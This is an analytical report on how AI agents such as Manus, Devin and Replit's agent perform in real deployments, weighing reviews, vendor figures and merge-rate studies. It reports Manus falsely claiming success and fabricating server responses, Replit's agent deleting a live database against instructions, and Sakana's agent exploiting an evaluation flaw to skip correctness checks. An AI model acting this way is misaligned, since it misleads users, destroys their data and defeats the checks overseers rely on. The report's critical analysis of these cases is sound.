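In March 2026, months after Manus went on general sale, The Rio Times gave it a much harder test. The newspaper's *Manus A.I. Review* describes how the agent had administrator access to two live websites for two weeks: a news portal of 180 pages in four languages and a financial news site with 74,000 articles. Its task was to find and fix problems that affect how the sites appear in search engines, and to publish translations.

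The most serious failures were false reports of success. Manus reported that 104 of 104 pages had passed its audit, but there were 180 on the server. It also reported that it had published an Italian edition, when it had only created a compressed file without uploading it. When the newspaper questioned such claims, Manus produced what looked like server responses describing pages that weren't there. A later Italian edition was the Spanish text in a different folder.

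In one job, the newspaper asked Manus for new search phrases of two to five words for 43 articles. Manus returned 37 phrases without mentioning the missing six, and 21 of the 37 were the old phrases cut off after about 40 characters. At most 16 of the 43 articles, or 37%, received a usable phrase.

The review warrants some caution because the reviewer is furious, graded the work alone, and lists 14 kinds of failure without saying how many tasks Manus attempted, so readers can't calculate an overall success rate. Some of the complaints are about faults that were already on the sites and that Manus failed to notice. The reviewer also acknowledges that Manus could fetch data and format a professional-looking report, as users also found in 2025. But the missing files and rows are not matters of opinion, and a server shortage during a beta can't explain them.

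The newspaper ended up building its own checks to catch errors before they reached readers, but each batch of fixes still took at least two rounds.

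## How the companies answered, and the records of use

Butterfly Effect answered the first bad reviews of Manus by pointing out that Manus was still in a closed beta. Cognition had been selling Devin since December 2024, so it couldn't give the same answer. Instead, it described Devin more modestly, gave users more ways to direct it, and published figures on how much of Devin's work customers accepted.

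### A narrower claim

About eighteen months after the launch, Cognition wrote *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, assessing Devin as a manager would an employee. The company called Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". It said Devin did best on jobs with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, such as fixing flaws found by a security scanner or moving code to a newer framework.

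The company acknowledged that Devin couldn't take an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgement, as a senior engineer could, and that it usually did worse when users gave it more instructions after it had started. It also said Devin needed to be given the colour codes and spacing for visual design. Outside users had already reported much of this, and Answer.AI had seen little point in handing over tasks as small as Devin needed.

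Cognition replied that Devin can do many such tasks at once. If an engineer spends ten hours writing instructions for a migration, and the same instructions work for 500 repositories, that is just over a minute of writing per repository. This is a good answer for a bank with thousands of similar files. It wouldn't have helped Answer.AI, whose 20 tasks had little in common. And the time spent checking results still grows with the number of repositories.

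Cognition now makes a stronger claim for Devin than it did at launch. It introduced Devin as the first "AI" software engineer, and in 2026 its website calls Devin "the first autonomous software engineer". The same page says the company's purpose is to work alongside people rather than replace meaningful work. But a buyer who reads only the title would expect Devin to handle an ambiguous project, and Cognition has said that it can't.

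### More ways to step in

According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Devin 2.0 added planning tools in April 2025 and a workspace where developers could inspect Devin's work, edit its files and run tests. The confidence ratings followed in May. Both changes can help a person catch a bad attempt early or avoid starting it.

They also take up human time, but that can be worth it. Consider again the invented job that takes 120 minutes by hand, or 45 minutes of briefing and checking if the agent succeeds. At a 30% success rate, using the agent takes an average of 129 minutes, because failed jobs must be redone by hand. Suppose ten minutes of joint planning raises the success rate to 50%. The average falls to 55 + 0.5 × 120 = 115 minutes, so working less independently makes the agent faster than doing the job by hand.

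Replit, an online coding platform, changed its product after a much worse failure. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an app with it and had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company in effect accepted that instructions to the agent were not a reliable safeguard. It began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

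In February 2025 Sakana AI, a startup in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes low-level programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. It reported that some of these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code. Sakana had published enough for outsiders to repeat the measurement, and they found errors within days. The company then took back the claim, apologised and promised to revise the work. It acknowledged that the agent had exploited a flaw in the evaluation software that let it avoid the check for correct results.

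Cognition has made a milder admission about agents in general. In October 2026 it released Devin Oncall, which investigates faults in running software. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that until the past year agents had been "too eager to declare they had found the answer". They reported that the new product handled half of the incidents at one customer, AngelList, entirely on its own, which left people to finish the other half. Few of Cognition's customer stories include a completion rate.

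### Figures from Cognition and its customers

As proof of progress, Cognition reported in the performance review that customers had merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% the year before. A pull request is a proposed change to a code base, which its maintainers merge or reject.

Cognition selected the data and did not say how many requests each percentage was based on or which customers they came from. A merge rate can also double without any improvement in the agent. For example, if customers merge 80% of routine fixes and 20% of everything else, the overall rate rises from 35% to 68% when routine fixes grow from 25% to 80% of the agent's work. Cognition credits the rise partly to Devin's better understanding of large code bases, which is plausible, but over the same period Cognition was also learning which work to recommend Devin for.

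The review also compares Devin's speed with an engineer's, but Cognition doesn't report how long people spent preparing Devin's work and checking it. At one bank, Devin migrated each file in three to four hours, against 30 to 40 for an engineer. At another customer, it fixed security flaws in 1.5 minutes each instead of 30. One large organisation saved 5–10% of its total developer time by using Devin for security fixes. This figure is more useful than the twentyfold speedup because it covers all of the developers' work. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* adds that Mercedes-Benz finished an eight-month modernisation project in eight days. Cognition chose these cases, so they are unlikely to include a customer whose project failed.

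In June 2026 Cognition tried to measure the value of Devin's work more systematically. For its paper *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), 126 users at business customers reviewed 258 of their own Devin sessions and estimated how long each would have taken without Devin. Cognition used their answers to build and test an AI system that makes the same estimate for any session. On the 233 sessions kept for testing, about half of the system's estimates were within a factor of two of the user's, and the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.74 on a logarithmic scale.

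The users' answers are the weak point. The system's first estimates were consistently lower than theirs, so Cognition scaled them up with the formula h = 2.28 × m^0.923, where m is the system's estimate in hours and h is the corrected one. A two-hour estimate becomes 4.3 hours. Cognition argues that errors in single sessions cancel out over many sessions. This is true of random errors, but if most users make the same error, the correction builds it into every later estimate. People can badly misjudge how AI tools affect their speed. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) cites an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%, although they had expected to gain time.

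Cognition lists most of the study's other problems itself. The users volunteered, so enthusiastic users may be over-represented. They also chose which sessions to include and may have left out ones they abandoned. Some answered in interviews with Cognition. The study doesn't measure quality, so a merged change that later causes a serious bug still counts as a gain.

The result is also hard to treat as time saved. The system discounts work the user had already done in the instructions and gives failed sessions no credit, but it doesn't subtract the time people spend supervising Devin, least of all on the failures. For the invented job above, with a 30% success rate, the estimate would average 0.3 × 120 = 36 productive minutes per job, while the team actually lost nine. In *AI should earn its keep*, which introduces a productivity guarantee for customers, Cognition accepts that the estimate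 is no substitute for measuring return on investment.

The best-known figure comes from Citigroup. Wen Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*, reports that the bank's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors on 13 October 2026 that 14,000 of its engineers use Devin. She said Devin had made in-house development more efficient, and that the bank had cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year by bringing work in-house. Her statement is better evidence than a case study on Cognition's site, since it comes from the customer and a bank has reason to be careful about what it tells investors.

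The figure counts users, so an engineer who asks Devin a question about old code once a month adds as much to it as one who gives it ten jobs a day. The fall in vendor spending shows that employees took over work from contractors, but Fraser doesn't say how much of that was due to Devin and how much to the bank's decision to do more itself. Large deployments also need a lot of human organisation. Dina (2026), in *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*, quotes the consultancy McKinsey as saying that scaling Devin "across 2,000 developers" is "a completely different thing". McKinsey sells help with this, but the slow spread of most business software suggests that it has a point.

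### Devin's public pull requests

Outsiders can inspect Devin's pull requests in public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, but not its work at Citigroup. Li and colleagues collected 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents in a dataset called AIDev, which had grown to 932,791 by the time of *AIDev* (2026). In projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's mark of popularity, maintainers had merged 48.9% of Devin's pull requests by June 2025, compared with 76.8% of those from people.

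GitHub Copilot's agent seems to have done worse than Devin, with 38.2% of its requests merged, but nearly a third were still open. Among the requests they had settled, maintainers merged 50% of Devin's, 54% of Copilot's and between 62% and 75% for the other three agents. Some of the gap between these two and the other three may come from whose account opens the request. Devin and Copilot use their own accounts, while the others use the account of the developer who launched them, and that developer may discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it.

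Several later studies selected different subsets of the same data. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, included projects with over 100 stars. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, took popular Python projects, added newer pull requests and left out those still open. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only closed requests, in projects with permissive licences, that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Amplifying's *Devin*, a page with more recent results, tracks Devin's work across public GitHub, including small personal projects.

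| Source | Devin's pull requests | Period | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,729, projects with at least 500 stars | Dec 2024–June 2025 | 48.9% |
| Kraishan | 4,827, projects with over 100 stars | Dec 2024–July 2025 | 53.8% |
| *Comparing AI Coding Agents* | 2,252, closed and reviewed or discussed | Dec 2024–July 2025 | 61.6% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 1,355, closed, popular Python projects | Nov 2024–Nov 2025 | 37.8% |
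| Amplifying | 63,599, public GitHub | 22 June–16 Aug 2026 | 60.3% |
| Amplifying | 83,590, public GitHub | 24 Aug–18 Oct 2026 | 70.4% |

The four rates from 2025 cover roughly the same months and range from 38% to 62%, so the merge rate can vary by more than 20 points depending on the sample. Cognition's 67% is higher than all four. The public record doesn't confirm that figure, but it could still be right, because most of the "hundreds of thousands" of merged requests Cognition counts must come from private code, where customers can choose suitable work for Devin.

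Amplifying used the same method for both of its counts, so the ten-point rise between them is more informative. Devin may have improved in those two months, but its users may also have changed. Each count covered the latest 12,600 or so requests, which came from 1,756 people in the first count and 1,220 in the second. With about ten requests per person in the second count, a few busy users can shift the result.

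A low merge rate can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. In some of the others, somebody else had already fixed the problem.

### What a merge can and can't prove

When a maintainer of an established project reads a stranger's change and merges it, that is good evidence the change was worth having. Most of Devin's merges don't look like that. In Amplifying's autumn count, 86.9% of the merged pull requests had no review on record, down from 95.1% in the summer, and half were merged within 23 minutes. Russo (2026) found in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that 57.7% of merges across the coding agents in AIDev came within six minutes of the request.

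The person who merges an agent's work is often the one who asked for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in the average project, only about a quarter of agents' pull requests involved anyone besides their author. A developer who merges an agent's work into a personal project after a few minutes applies a much looser standard than Cognition's own FrontierCode.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' requests, but points out that maintainers can read a change without leaving a trace. Li and colleagues found no explicit review for 58% of agents' requests and 75% of people's, although *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found review comments missing more often on agents' requests. Devin's merge rate rose between Amplifying's two counts while recorded reviews became more common, so a decline in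 checking can't explain the increase. In company-owned projects and those with at least ten stars, people reviewed about half of Devin's merged requests in the autumn.

A merge also doesn't show that Devin worked unaided. Amplifying notes that many of the commits (saved changes) in Devin's pull requests appear under the developer's name, and that crediting Devin proves neither sole authorship nor autonomy. A person may have rewritten half of the code before merging it. The Liquid AI engineer who expected Devin to do 30–50% of a job could have merged every pull request this way.

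The rate at which merged work is later undone gives some idea of its quality. Kraishan found that 14.5% of Devin's merged pull requests were followed within 90 days by a revert, a commit that undoes an earlier one, compared with 11.5% of people's and 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex. The method is crude because it counts any commit labelled as a revert that touches the file the pull request changed most, and that commit may have undone somebody else's change. Kraishan also could not adjust for Devin receiving different tasks.

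Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they looked for later fixes to the same files and had two people and an AI judge decide whether each one repaired the earlier change. Only 3.7% of Devin's merged changes needed such a fix within 30 days, and Devin itself wrote nearly three-quarters of the fixes. For all five agents together, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for people's merged changes in the same projects (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

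Two other studies disagree about whether agents' code causes more problems than people's. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked 182 projects for a year and found that agents' code needed corrective work at a 46% higher rate than people's. The burden was larger in projects that merged more changes without review. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with as many from people, and found that the agents' requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of 1,210 merged repairs by agents, concluded that a merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

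Rejections lower Devin's success rate more than later repairs do. Of every 100 pull requests in Kraishan's sample, maintainers merged about 54. If 3.7% of those then needed a verified fix, about 52 would have held up after a month. The public record therefore supports a fairly favourable view of the work people accept from Devin, but it can't show how much of their own time they put into it.

### Devin Bots

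On 17 November 2026 Cognition introduced Devin Bots, which run projects for days or weeks. A user might ask a Bot for an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot divides the work among several Devin agents and keeps the Android app up to date as the iPhone version changes. It joins the team's Slack as a member, and Cognition says it contacts people when it is blocked or needs a decision. Wen Shao quotes Wu as saying that software is becoming "self-driving", though "it's always up to the human where we're driving to".

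Cognition told Wen Shao that use of the Bots had grown tenfold in two weeks among dozens of early customers. New products often grow quickly from a small base, and the figure doesn't show how many projects the Bots finished.

The company limits what a Bot can reach. Each runs on a separate cloud computer, away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops. Administrators decide which repositories and tools it can use, and can give it a budget. Network controls are meant to stop it from sending data out without permission, even if it follows malicious instructions hidden in something it reads.

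A restriction like this would have protected Lemkin's database. It is less effective against mistakes in code that the Bot is allowed to change, which can build up for several weeks before anyone looks closely. Catching those mistakes early requires the Bot to recognise when it needs help. In Answer.AI's trial, Devin spent more than a day on an impossible deployment without recognising that it needed help.
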